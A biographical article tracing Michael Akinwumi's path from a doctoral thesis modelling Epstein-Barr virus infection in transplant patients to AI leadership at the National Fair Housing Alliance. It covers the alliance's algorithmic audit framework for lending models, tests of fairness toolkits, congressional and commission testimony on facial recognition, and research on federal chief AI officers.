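# Michael Akinwumi's career: from applied mathematics to AI officer at the National Fair Housing Alliance

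## Training in mathematics and first work in data science

Michael Akinwumi is an applied mathematician who leads work on artificial intelligence at the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation that fights discrimination in housing and lending. He was working there by September 2021, having previously written a doctoral thesis on a virus and built machine-learning systems for financial companies. NFHA employs a mathematician because banks, insurers and landlords now use formulas to make or inform many of the decisions it monitors, such as whether to grant a mortgage and at what price, how much to charge for insurance, and which applicant to accept as a tenant. These formulas can discriminate without anyone intending it, and detecting this requires statistics.

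The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is a non-profit and the trade association for more than 170 fair housing organisations across the country. Its programmes include public education, policy work, consulting for companies and enforcement of the law. NFHA gave its reasons for hiring technical staff in its *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022). Citing an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, it wrote that mortgage lenders were 80 per cent more likely to turn down Black applicants than their white counterparts, 70 per cent more likely to turn down Native Americans and 40 per cent more likely to turn down Latinos. It added that 90 per cent of landlords use screening algorithms, and that people rejected by an algorithm have no clear way to correct a mistake or get an explanation.

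NFHA is an advocate here, and the cause of a gap in denial rates can't be determined from the gap alone. It could be the algorithm, the data behind it, a loan officer's judgement, or a difference between applicants that the comparison missed. Telling these apart calls for mathematical training.

### What the law forbids

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968. The Act bans discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes on seven grounds, legally termed protected classes: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and family status. A landlord may refuse someone with a history of unpaid rent, but generally may not refuse a couple because they have small children.

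The most obvious breach is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, an agent tells a Black caller that a flat has gone, then shows it to a white caller the same afternoon. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended the harm. A landlord who accepts only tenants with full-time jobs, for instance, shuts out disabled people whose benefits would cover the rent, when he could have protected himself just as well by asking for proof of income from any source.

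Software often discriminates through a proxy, a word or data field that stands in for a protected characteristic. For example, a lender may delete race from its records but keep the postcode. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a model that lowers scores for certain postcodes also lowers them for Black applicants. Steering is a different form of discrimination, in which home seekers are directed towards or away from areas because of a protected characteristic. It can happen without any refusal, as when an agent shows a Latino couple houses only in Latino districts although they asked about the whole city and could afford it.

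Akinwumi came from medicine to problems such as detecting bias caused by the use of postcodes in decisions about applicants. This bias is harder to detect than an agent's lie about a flat, which two phone calls may be enough to expose, because the harm appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions and accounts for all other differences between the applicants.

### A virus in equations

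Akinwumi (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that he was a first-generation college student who paid his rent and tuition by tutoring mathematics. The University of Alberta, in Canada, awarded him a doctorate in applied mathematics in 2017. His thesis is titled *Modeling the Kinetics of EBV in Primary Carriers and Transplant Recipeints*. One copy of the university's record of it shows no author, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians and their supervisors, lists the same title, with the same misspelt last word, in its entry *Michael Akinwumi*. He has also confirmed the thesis's subject, the Epstein-Barr virus (EBV). In November 2025, when the Epstein affair was in the news, he joked that people kept asking whether he had updated his "Epstein equations".

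EBV is the Epstein-Barr virus, a herpesvirus that more than 95 per cent of adults carry, most without ever noticing. It can cause glandular fever (infectious mononucleosis). In people with transplanted organs, it also plays a part in post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder, a more dangerous illness in which white blood cells multiply out of control and may form a lymphoma. Transplant doctors face a trade-off, because the drugs that stop a patient's immune system from attacking the new organ also weaken its defence against the virus. The thesis tried to quantify this trade-off.

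Akinwumi had two supervisors. Michael Y. Li is a mathematician whose research areas include differential equations, infectious disease and the interaction between viruses and immune responses, according to the University of Alberta's page *Michael Y Li, PhD*. Jutta Preiksaitis worked in the university's department of medicine. In *Incidence of Epstein Barr Virus (EBV) DNAemia*, Burton, Mabilangan and Preiksaitis (2018) studied transplant patients who had never been infected with the virus but whose organ donors had.

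The model follows the virus through B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. It is based on a theory of the virus's life cycle called the germinal centre model. The virus first infects naive B cells, which have not yet met a target. According to *The Cycle of EBV Infection Explains Persistence*, the infected cells then become activated and multiply, with all the virus's known latent genes switched on. They pass through a germinal centre, a site in the lymph tissue where B cells normally multiply and mature, and become long-lived memory B cells. The virus is inactive in these cells, so the immune system has little to attack. Occasionally the virus reactivates in a memory cell, which releases new virus that infects more naive cells, and the cycle starts again. Killer lymphocytes attack infected cells at the stages where the virus is active.

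Mathematicians usually turn such a cycle into a set of equations, one for each population, that track how fast it grows or shrinks. A simple textbook equation for infected cells, much smaller than anything a thesis would need, looks like this:

dI/dt = βNV − δI − kIT

The left side is the rate at which the number of infected cells (I) changes. New infections arise when naive cells (N) meet free virus (V), at a rate β. Infected cells die naturally at a rate δ, and killer lymphocytes (T) destroy them at a rate k. Researchers can use equations of this kind to calculate a basic reproduction number, the average number of new infected cells that one infected cell produces when almost every other cell is healthy, and the infection takes hold if that number is above one.

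To study transplant patients, Akinwumi coupled his model of the infection to models of the drugs that prevent rejection, so that the drugs changed the rates in the coupled model. For instance, a drug that suppresses killer lymphocytes lowers their number or slows their activation, which changes how the count of infected cells rises. The key quantities are the peak count, the time it takes to reach that peak, and the set point, which is the steady level at which the infection settles.

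The model reproduced patterns that doctors see in clinical data. Three rates strongly influenced the course of a first infection: how fast the virus infects naive B cells, how fast infected cells multiply in the germinal centre, and how fast killer lymphocytes specific to the virus become active. The initial dose of virus affected how high the number of infected memory cells rose and how soon it peaked.

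In the model, the usual three to six months of antiviral treatment made little difference to the number of infected memory B cells. Even a perfect antiviral, which no real drug is, would need three years to clear the virus from them. Yet the usual course appeared to lower the peak amount of virus if it began at the time of the transplant. The likely reason for the difference is that antivirals interrupt the virus as it copies itself, and the virus is dormant in memory cells. The drugs can prevent new cells from becoming infected, but they don't speed up the death of memory cells that already are.

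The thesis also compared two drugs that doctors give around the time of a transplant. Antithymocyte globulin destroys T cells, which include the main killer lymphocytes. Basiliximab blocks a signal that T cells need to multiply but leaves most of them alive. The simulations combined each drug with the maintenance drugs that transplant patients keep taking. With antithymocyte globulin, the virus and the infected memory cells peaked later and higher than with basiliximab, and they also settled later and at higher levels. Clinical reports are consistent with these results. *Comparison of Post-Transplantation Lymphoproliferative Disorder Risk and Prognostic Factors* cites evidence that a first infection with the virus, combined with T-cell-depleting drugs and maintenance treatment, can turn B cells malignant.

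The drug comparisons are simulations, not clinical trials, and they depend on the assumptions of the germinal centre model. Other biologists have proposed instead that the virus infects memory B cells directly. A model of the virus is also of little use when the tumour carries no Epstein-Barr virus, which is true of up to half of all cases of the transplant disorder.

### Patients instead of simulations

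A year after his doctorate, Akinwumi was second author of a study of real patients, which A. C. Peters, M. S. Akinwumi, C. Cervera and colleagues published in *Transplantation* in 2018. This appears to be the same Akinwumi, because the name is uncommon, the initials match the full name given by Civic Science Fellows, Michael Segun Akinwumi, and the study is on the same subject as his thesis.

The team studied the records of 4,171 adults who received organ transplants at one centre between 1984 and 2013, of whom 109 (about 2.6 per cent) developed the disorder. The researchers used Cox regression, which compares how quickly an event occurs in different groups while holding other factors constant. A hazard ratio of 2 means that new cases appear twice as fast in one group as in the other. The ratio was 7.7 for patients with no sign of past Epstein-Barr infection before the transplant and 2.1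 for those who received a heart, lung or other thoracic organ. Without adjustment for other factors, the lack of past infection raised the risk of early disease more than eighteenfold and that of late disease about fivefold. The thesis had tried to model patients without past infection, who meet the virus for the first time while drugs are suppressing their immune system.

The paper's most useful result is its conclusion that monitoring patients' blood for the virus probably had little to do with a fall in early disease. In 2001 the centre began to measure the amount of virus in the blood of patients whose infection history did not match their donor's, and the risk of early disease then fell from 1.9 to 0.8 per cent. But when the researchers split the patients by infection history, they found the improvement among those who had already carried the virus before surgery and no sign of it among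 those who had not, the group the monitoring was meant to help. A more recent review, *Post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder after solid organ transplantation*, still treats the question as open. It reports a possible decline in early cases linked to the virus, with better surveillance as one explanation, while late cases without the virus are stable or increasing.

The method applies to housing more directly than the thesis does. A regression that compares outcomes for two groups of patients, holding age, organ and other factors equal, is similar to one that compares outcomes for two groups of mortgage applicants, holding income and debt equal. Breaking down an average to see who benefited is just as useful for analyzing a lender's approval rate. The abstract of the 2018 paper does not state how much of the analysis was Akinwumi's own.

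### Fintech, banking and insurance

Much less is on record about his commercial work. According to the staff biography on the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Michael Akinwumi, PhD* page, he led "governance engineering, recommender systems, and machine learning solutions" for fintech (companies that deliver financial services mainly through software), banking, insurance and other sectors.

Governance engineering has no settled definition, but it usually means building checks into an automated system so that a company can show it follows its own rules and the law. These checks can include tests before release, records of who approved what, and alarms for when the system drifts. A recommender system predicts what a customer is likely to want based on the past behavior of that customer and similar ones. A bank might use one to choose which credit card to advertise to whom. Machine learning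 is the broader technique of fitting a program to past examples so that it can make predictions about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a driver will file a claim.

All three are relevant to fair housing law. A recommender that offers better mortgages only to some neighbourhoods can end up steering, and a model trained on past lending decisions can learn any bias in them. Akinwumi's biographies do not record whether he met such problems in his own systems or what he did about them.

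They also name no employers and give no dates. The Civic Science Fellows profile repeats the NFHA text almost word for word, so it is not an independent source. The Eagleton Science and Politics Program (2024), which hosted his fellowship at Rutgers University, wrote more modestly that he had "specialized in" governance engineering and machine learning. *Michael Akinwumi*, an author's note in the science magazine Nautilus, describes the banking work as retail banking, which serves ordinary customers. He talked about his career in an April 2025 podcast, but the show notes on Podchaser's *#147 Responsible AI in housing, financial services, NFHA AI Conf* (2025) name no companies. Searches for employers found nothing that could safely be tied to him rather than to a namesake.

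If all of Akinwumi's commercial work came after his doctorate, it lasted at most about four years, between 2017 and September 2021. If some of it came before or during his studies, it may have lasted longer. By 4 September 2021, the date of the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Let Me In* (2021), a notice for another podcast, he was head of implementation for the alliance's new programme on bias in housing and lending technology.

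## Chief tech equity officer: auditing housing and lending algorithms, 2021 to 2023

Akinwumi probably joined NFHA between 2020 and early September 2021. The alliance created its Tech Equity Team in 2020, according to Associations Now's *Housing Group Hosts Hackathon to Promote Tech Equity*, so I take that year as the lower limit. The team was already hiring early the next year. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Job Announcement Data Engineer* set a deadline of 26 February 2021 and described a mandate to reduce, and eventually eliminate, bias in housing and mortgage technology. The podcast notice of 4 September called Akinwumi head of implementation, while a press release of 13 September, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge NIST to Promote Equitable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), called him chief tech equity officer. It's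 unclear whether the alliance promoted him in between or described one job in two ways.

Akinwumi had worked in industries that the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had spent decades challenging. According to a biography in NFHA's *Virtual Briefing* (2022), he limited regulatory risk at a fintech, managed a bank's recommender system and introduced machine learning into an insurer's pricing of car and property cover. At NFHA he set up an internship programme for three young people of colour, all of whom the alliance later hired. By late 2022 the initiative had a data scientist, a data engineer, a cloud developer and two analysts, according to NFHA.

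### The Facebook case

NFHA traces the team's origin to a 2018 lawsuit, in which the alliance and three of its member organisations sued Facebook in federal court in New York. They alleged that Facebook's advertising tools let landlords and brokers hide housing adverts from groups such as women and families with children. This kind of exclusion is hard to detect because a family that never sees an advert, unlike one turned away by an agent, doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

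Facebook settled in March 2019 and agreed to move housing, job and credit adverts into a separate system where advertisers could not target people by age, sex or postcode. On its *National Fair Housing Alliance* page, the trade outlet HousingWire lists a headline from 19 March about "massive changes" to the platform.

Lisa Rice, NFHA's president, told a US Senate subcommittee that the alliance had dealt with automated scoring and pricing since its early settlements with insurers such as Allstate and State Farm (Rice, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*). She said the Facebook litigation made it "even more clear" that technology was the new frontier of civil rights, and that NFHA therefore founded the division that Akinwumi heads. NFHA settled the case in 2019 and formed the team in 2020, which fits her account.

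### First statements in the post

Akinwumi's first known statement as chief tech equity officer was about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate lenders. In June 2021 NIST published a draft on managing bias in AI and invited comments. More than 30 organisations replied in a joint letter dated 10 September. FedScoop's *Civil rights organizations want nondiscrimination steps laid out in NIST's AI guidance* summarised the letter as 12 recommendations.

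The signatories' most consequential recommendation was to broaden the term "model risk" to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers. Banks had traditionally understood it as the danger of losing money through a faulty model. Under that definition, a profitable model could pass its risk review while wrongly excluding Latino borrowers. Akinwumi said in his statement that AI risk analysis should work "hand in hand with discrimination risk analysis".

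Later that month he gave an interview to Government Matters. *NFHA's Chief Tech Equity Officer, Michael Akinwumi, Discusses AI Bias* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2021) summarises his position that AI can perpetuate discrimination and can also help to address it. Someone who believes both has a reason to inspect models individually, since a blanket ban would also remove those that treat applicants more fairly than a loan officer would.

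### Purpose, Process, and Monitoring

Five months later, Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) published *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, which sets out a framework for auditing the algorithms behind credit scores, insurance scores, mortgage decisions, loan prices, housing adverts and tenant screening. Snigdha Sharma was an analyst on Akinwumi's team. In slides for a briefing that March, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) defined an algorithmic audit as a review of a system's environment, inputs, functions, outputs and results.

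The authors built on the NIST draft, a 2011 guide to model risk from US bank regulators, and CRISP-DM, an industry template for data projects. They argued that traditional fair lending analysis often focuses too narrowly on a model's inputs and statistical outputs, so their audit begins before any code is written and continues after the model is in use. They list questions to ask and reports to demand but set few pass marks, so auditors must mostly judge for themselves what counts as a failure.

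Suppose a mortgage lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall seriously behind on payments within two years, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. All the figures for this lender are invented.

The auditor starts with the model's purpose, asking what business problem it addresses, whose interests it serves, how the lender measures those interests, what the algorithm optimises and where the lender intends to use it. The evidence includes the project's goals and requirements, a description of the data, the planned measures of accuracy and fairness, and the cut-off. If the lender says it wants fewer defaults but has set the algorithm to maximise interest income, the auditor has found a mismatch between the stated goal and the real one.

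The cut-off matters as much as the model. With a limit of 5 per cent predicted risk, the lender might approve 72 per cent of white applicants and 54 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Raising the limit to 6 per cent might change the approval rates to 78 and 64 per cent, a ratio of 0.82, with the same model. The paper sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and some analysts apply that rule to lending. The most serious failure at this stage is a system so potentially harmful that nobody should build it, a possibility the paper explicitly allows for.

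Next, in the process stage, the auditor examines how the lender built the model, starting with the staff. The paper recommends diverse teams trained in fair lending, privacy and civil rights, arguing that they are more likely to spot problems early.

The auditor then examines the data. The lender must document its sources, explain how it chose the fields and produce two reports. The imbalance report shows how each field is distributed across outcomes and protected groups, and the missingness report shows where records have gaps. For example, rent-payment history might be missing for 8 per cent of white applicants and 24 per cent of Black applicants. If the lender fills each gap with a zero, the model will treat people whose landlords never reported their payments as people who never paid. The auditor should question whether that field is fit for use.

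After the data comes the model itself. The auditor reviews the training method, the settings, any fairness constraints and the results of tests for proxies, such as whether the chosen fields together predict an applicant's race. The lender should also show that it chose the least discriminatory alternative, meaning the model that does the least harm to protected groups while still meeting the business objective. Suppose it trained three candidates:

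| Candidate | Accuracy score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 72% | 54% | 0.75 |
| B | 0.79 | 71% | 60% | 0.85 |
| C | 0.74 | 68% | 62% | 0.91 |

The accuracy score is the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A coin toss would score 0.5. If the lender decided at the Purpose stage that it needed at least 0.78, A and B qualify but C does not. B is less discriminatory than A, and a lender that chose A for an extra 0.01 of accuracy would struggle to defend that choice. This step follows from disparate impact law.

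The auditor also compares the model's results on training data and test data, because a model that is accurate or fair only on the training data isn't reliable. Then the auditor reads explanations for individual applicants in the riskiest and safest tenths, using a sample that includes every racial group. Finally, the lender must write down the model's limits. For example, a model trained on home purchase loans may not work for refinancing.

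**Monitoring.** Once the model is making real decisions, the auditor compares new applicants with those in the training data. A significant change in the pattern of missing data is a warning sign, and the authors say it can especially harm consumers of colour. One of the measures they recommend is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of people in band i in the training data, pᵢ is the share in that band now, and the formula sums the results for all bands. If the training data had 30 per cent of applicants in the high-risk band, 50 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the low-risk band, and a year later the shares are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the index is about 0.19. Credit modellers commonly treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so this lender should investigate. It should also recalculate its fairness measures,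 because the overall distribution can stay stable while one group's approval rate falls. Depending on the results, the lender may need to retrain the model, patch it or retire it.

Monitoring also covers security. In a membership inference attack, an outsider works out whether a person's record was in the training data, which can reveal, for instance, that a lender once refused them. The auditor checks for defences such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the results.

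### Limits of the audit

Almost every step requires the lender's cooperation. An outsider can't inspect training data, rejected candidates or reports on missing data, and the paper offers no alternative method for someone who sees only the decisions. The joint letter to NIST comes closest to addressing this. In it, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2021) and its co-signatories urged federal agencies to make companies assess their own systems for discrimination and, as far as possible, publish the results, which independent auditors could then check.

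Missing data on race is a harder problem. Akinwumi and his co-authors refer repeatedly to "available protected class data" without explaining what to do when there isn't any. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report applicants' race and sex, but lenders generally may not ask about race for a car loan or credit card, and landlords often have no such records. Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates add errors. Rice's 2024 list of the division's research topics included the balance between consumers' privacy and the need for data to detect bias.

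Even with full access, an auditor couldn't tell from a lender's data how many rejected applicants would have repaid, because the lender only has repayment records for people it lent to. Measures of fairness can also conflict. When groups have different default rates in the data, a model usually can't equalise both approval rates and error rates. The paper tells auditors to check which measures the lender chose, but doesn't say which should take priority.

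The framework is voluntary, too. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's launch press release (2022), Akinwumi said it would "drastically limit the capacity of models to harm consumers" if the industry embraced it. The alliance reported more than 300 downloads by late 2022 and said Ohio's state government was using the framework on its own systems. His team had also audited a home-valuation model and was auditing one that guesses age and sex from images. The alliance's account gives no findings from either audit, so there is little public evidence of what problems the method detects in practice.

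The framework's use also raises a question of independence. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2023) announced that it would use the framework to evaluate algorithms from its own partnership with FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software to lenders. Rice, who co-wrote the framework, cited it in the first footnote of her Senate testimony and called it "state-of-the-art".

### Testing the tools

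Searching for a less discriminatory model requires software. According to the 2022 paper, existing fairness tools needed more research before anyone could judge whether they suited housing and lending. Akinwumi led a comparison of nine free toolkits, and his team used federal mortgage data to test three of them in depth: IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and scikit-fairness.

The National Fair Housing Alliance reported that all three could help with the search, but each could pursue only one objective at a time. None could improve fairness for several groups at once, or reduce bias against one group while also raising accuracy. This is a serious weakness for lenders, which have to consider Black applicants, women and older borrowers together while still predicting defaults.

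NFHA also reported that none of the tools used disparate impact as a measure of fairness. This is misleading as it stands, because AI Fairness 360 has a function with that name, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. The alliance may have meant the full legal test, which also covers business need and alternatives, neither of which a ratio can measure.

To develop better methods, the team obtained mortgage data from a large commercial provider and loaded 40 million records onto its own platform. It also built software to extract text from documents in NFHA's lawsuits and to search property websites for possible violations. The team helped the public most directly through Frontdoor, a website that matched tenants with emergency rent assistance during the pandemic. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2021) announced a $20,000 prize for the site in December 2021.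 About 667 people later received an average of $5,000 each through it.

### The 2023 hackathon

NFHA held its first Tech Equity Hackathon at American University in Washington from 16 to 18 June 2023. Akinwumi told Associations Now that the teams building financial models often don't resemble the people they serve, and he wanted to bring a wider range of people into the field. NFHA approached computer science departments at historically Black colleges and paid for travel and lodging. UrbanGeekz's *NFHA Hosts Hackathon to Remove AI Bias in Housing & Lending Sectors* (2023) reported 30 participants. The outlet also partnered with NFHA to promote the event.

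The teams worked on an automated valuation model, which estimates a home's value from data such as its size, location and recent sales nearby. They had to test it for racial bias, measure any bias, find the data fields responsible, describe the potential harm and recommend policies that would reduce the bias without making the valuations worse. Choosing a benchmark for any such test is difficult because, if buyers pay less for similar houses in Black neighbourhoods, a model can predict sale prices perfectly and still reproduce the discount.

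Yoshi M. Bird, Qilin Tong and Nicholas Bowen won the $25,000 first prize, and a team of four won $15,000 for second place. Those two prizes made up the advertised $40,000. Everyone else received $100. In Technical.ly's *Check out the winners of the National Fair Housing Alliance's first Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023), Akinwumi said the winners were the only team to apply several machine-learning models to find what was driving the bias. They had also written recommendations for specific federal agencies. Neither Technical.ly nor NFHA's announcement reported how much bias the winning team found. John Merrill, a co-founder of FairPlay, was one of the four judges.

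Coverage of the event drew on The Markup's 2021 investigation of mortgage lending. Associations Now repeated its national figure for Black applicants, added that lenders in Waco, Texas, were 200 per cent more likely to reject Latino applicants, and attributed both disparities to "AI bias". Both figures essentially match those in *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, WCCB Charlotte's reprint of the investigation, which gives more than 200 per cent for Waco, or over three times as likely. The reporters had analysed more than two million applications and controlled for 17 factors.

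The coverage got the explanation wrong, because The Markup measured lenders' decisions and not their software alone. Emmanuel Martinez, one of the reporters, told Marketplace (2021) that biased algorithms were a crucial driver but that there was "still certainly a human element". The public mortgage data also leave out credit scores, so the analysis could not compare applicants with the same score.

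In its 2022 statement, NFHA aimed to reduce the gap in denial rates from The Markup's range of 40 to 80 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, but set no deadline. Better algorithms can close only the part of that gap that algorithms cause, and nobody has established how large that part is.

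## Chief responsible AI officer: duties and policy advice

Akinwumi was chief responsible AI officer by 8 March 2024, when the National Fair Housing Alliance issued the press release *NFHA’s Chief Responsible AI Officer To Testify* (2024). By 1 April 2025 the alliance was calling him chief AI officer. He also heads the Responsible AI Lab, according to the alliance's undated event biography *Dr. Michael Akinwumi*. A copy of the staff page from February 2026 still had the older title, but *Guiding State AI Policy with Actionable Data-Driven Insights* (Yanovitzky and Akinwumi, 2026), a set of slides from August 2026, lists him as chief AI officer.

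No source shows that his duties changed when his title did. The event biography mentions blockchain and advice to AI companies, which the staff page does not, but conference biographies are often broader than job descriptions.

According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's staff page, which has the fullest list of his duties, Akinwumi writes and carries out the alliance's policies on responsible AI, assesses the risks of AI in housing and lending, educates employees and represents the alliance in discussions with industry. The page gives no examples, but an internal policy of this kind would usually settle whether an investigator may paste a tenant's complaint, with her name and medical details, into a commercial chatbot. Staff training might cover how to recognise a proxy in a list of data fields. He might tell a company that sells tenant-screening software that its customers remain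 liable for discrimination even when they bought the model from someone else.

His policies are supposed to prioritize fairness, privacy, security, explainability, reliability and "non-algorithmic solutions". NFHA doesn't define the last phrase, but it probably means letting a person decide or solving the problem without software. For example, a landlord could read an applicant's rent receipts when she has too little credit history for a meaningful score.

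### The Responsible AI Lab

This reading of the phrase fits controllability, one of the lab's five workstreams, which covers when human alternatives should take precedence over automated systems. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Responsible AI Lab* page lists poor data, inadequate infrastructure and low public awareness of the harms as reasons to prefer human alternatives. In March 2024 the alliance called this workstream "Human-Centered Alternative Systems".

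The lab, a group of researchers and engineers, began with tech equity, which is now its workstream on fair access to housing through automated systems. The privacy workstream covers the conflict between protecting consumers' data and using it to find bias. The explainability workstream covers people's right to know why a system turned them down, and the reliability workstream covers testing whether a system is safe and valid enough to use in housing.

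In a 2024 study with FairPlay, a fairness software company, the alliance's Responsible AI Lab tested distribution matching on mortgage decisions. The method reduced disparities for Black and Hispanic borrowers by up to 13 per cent in underwriting and up to 20 per cent in pricing, with no loss of accuracy. If the underwriting figure is a relative reduction, an 18-point gap in approval rates would shrink, at most, to just under 16 points. The results were preliminary, and the partners wanted richer data to confirm them.

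That year the lab also entered a NIST challenge to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, partly out of concern about discriminatory property content. Some of its models were highly accurate at this, but less accurate at identifying which chatbot had produced a text.

### Facial recognition in housing

Akinwumi testified on 8 March 2024 before the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that investigates and advises but can't make rules. The commissioners were examining how the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used facial recognition.

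Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with stored templates. A one-to-one comparison checks whether someone is who she claims to be, as when a phone unlocks. A one-to-many comparison searches a database for an unknown face, such as that of a suspect on a shop's camera.

In his written testimony, *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Akinwumi (2024) accepted that facial recognition has real uses, such as replacing keys and fobs, helping police find missing people and helping banks detect fraud. But he argued that it can make face scans a condition of living in one's own home. Cameras that log every visitor may discourage tenants from meeting or protesting, and a system that recognises some faces poorly may lock residents out. A wrongful arrest can do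 harm long after the police drop the case, because a landlord may see it on a background check.

He cited the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, and research showing that the software is often less accurate for women and people of colour. He also cited two New York housing complexes, Knickerbocker Village and Atlantic Plaza Towers. Black women at Atlantic Plaza Towers, he wrote, were labelled "disruptive" just for spreading information.

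Akinwumi gave the commissioners a poor example of surveillance in public housing, Atlantic Plaza Towers. The newspaper headline in his own footnote describes a landlord who "wants" facial recognition in rent-stabilised buildings, which are private. His warnings about lending were also hypothetical. He suggested that a lender's system might confuse an applicant with someone who has bad credit, or that surveillance records might give a whole neighbourhood a reputation for risk, but he cited no case of either.

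Other sources had better evidence on public housing. HUD said it didn't use facial recognition itself, according to Government Executive's *Civil Rights commission digs into government use of facial recognition* (2024), but The Washington Post had found that HUD grants helped to spread it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2025) later confirmed that surveillance cameras in some federally funded public housing programmes include facial recognition.

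Akinwumi made five recommendations in his oral statement, according to the transcript, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *March Briefing* (2024):

- Agencies should test every system for discrimination as well as accuracy, with independent public audits.
- Residents should give informed consent and be able to opt out without penalty.
- Public housing should use the technology only where substantial evidence shows that it improves safety without compromising civil liberties.
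- Agencies should disclose what they use and let people challenge it.
- Human judgement should come first in critical decisions, such as access to housing.

The written version goes much further. It recommends that the Commission press Congress for a comprehensive AI law, investigate imported systems and promote training for federal staff. Two of its recommendations could benefit NFHA directly: that the Commission study the use of audit frameworks, including the alliance's own, and that public money support civil rights organisations.

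Akinwumi wanted a maximum rate of false matches from facial recognition for every racial, ethnic and gender group, with human review of each result. Pressed for a number, he guessed well under 1 per cent. If a camera in a busy building checked 500 innocent people a day against a list of trespassers, even a 1 per cent error rate would produce five false alarms daily. He didn't ask for a ban, although other witnesses came close. Clare Garvie of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that police should not use facial recognition in criminal investigations at all. Brian Finch, a lawyer speaking in a personal capacity, argued that a total ban would needlessly weaken law enforcement.

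The commissioners also asked whether an unbiased system was possible. Akinwumi thought some bias would always remain. A training set that exactly matches the US population still contains far fewer Native American faces than white ones, so the software has less to learn from. He said that mortgage lenders already had techniques for reducing bias in the data, the algorithm and the output, but that facial recognition needed significant research investment to develop its own. In the meantime, he said, a human should check the results.

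This is the weakest part of his proposal. Garvie described the case of Nijeer Parks, whom the software wrongly matched to a suspect. A police officer compared Parks's mugshot with the photo on a fake driving licence left at the scene and decided they showed the same man, confirming the error. Heather Roff, a researcher on military AI, warned that a person placed in the process might just be blamed for the machine's errors. She wanted investigators to find evidence that didn't come from automated systems, a more demanding safeguard than a second look at the same photograph.

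By June 2024, HUD had said it would not fund future grants that use facial recognition, according to the Center for American Progress (2024). Press reports about the cameras had prompted that promise, so it can't be credited to Akinwumi. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published its findings that September in *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). At that point no law expressly regulated federal use of the technology, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Commission on Civil Rights releases report* (2024).

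### Who should run AI in government?

In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days. These officials were to promote useful AI, manage its risks and decide when a system could skip some required safeguards. By late May the 24 largest agencies had all named one, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024).

In *From Policy to Practice*, Petrosyan and Akinwumi (2024) examined whether the appointees were qualified. They studied 16 officers, including eight in more detail who worked at agencies with influence over housing or lending. They gathered the officers' career histories from LinkedIn, press reports and official biographies, and compared them with a model job description. They based this description on the budget office's 21 listed duties, 14 advertisements for similar jobs in industry, senior government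 vacancies, a survey with 38 responses, and seven interviews.

They found that agencies had mostly promoted experienced managers with backgrounds in data, operations or policy. Few profiles mentioned applied work on AI, and they showed little sign of civil rights experience. HUD had chosen its chief financial officer, who had a business degree. The officer at Veterans Affairs had a bachelor's degree in social studies and about eight years' experience in technology. Of the eight, only the Justice Department's officer had a doctorate in computer science. By comparison, 13 of the 14 industry advertisements specified a background in computational sciences, and 11 required a master's degree or a doctorate.

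The study is better evidence of secrecy than of incompetence. None of the agencies approached for it supplied a job description, and the rules didn't require them to announce appointments publicly. The study acknowledges that a thin LinkedIn profile may omit relevant work, that its survey may be unrepresentative, and that one person could have answered twice. Consumer rights groups supplied 61 per cent of the responses, and one of the people quoted was an NFHA data engineer.

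Those consulted also disagreed about how much technical training matters. One said, "You cannot put a lawyer in this role and expect results." Thomas Meier, chief information officer for the Massachusetts state auditor, valued executive experience and the ability to solve problems more than a particular degree. The paper mostly sided with the technologists, but warned that strict degree requirements could exclude good candidates. Akinwumi, a mathematician with a very similar job, was hardly neutral on this question. The bank Wells Fargo sponsored the research.

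The study recommended that agencies publish their officers' qualifications, adopt common hiring criteria, provide more training, report on civil rights work and define success in terms the public can understand. In September 2024 the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) urged the budget office to review the study. The role has outlasted the administration that created it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, one of the eight agencies, was recruiting for the position in spring 2026 at a salary of up to $289,915, according to a job-board copy of its listing, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Job in Washington, DC* (2026).

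### Advice for state legislators

Akinwumi also became a Civic Science Fellow at Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute of Politics in 2024, with funding from the Rita Allen Foundation. According to Civic Science Fellows, his assignment was to write guidance for state legislators on regulating AI. *The State AI Preparedness Project* (2024), a New Jersey State Policy Lab article he co-wrote, reports that the number of AI bills in state legislatures rose from just over 200 in 2023 to nearly 700 in 2024.

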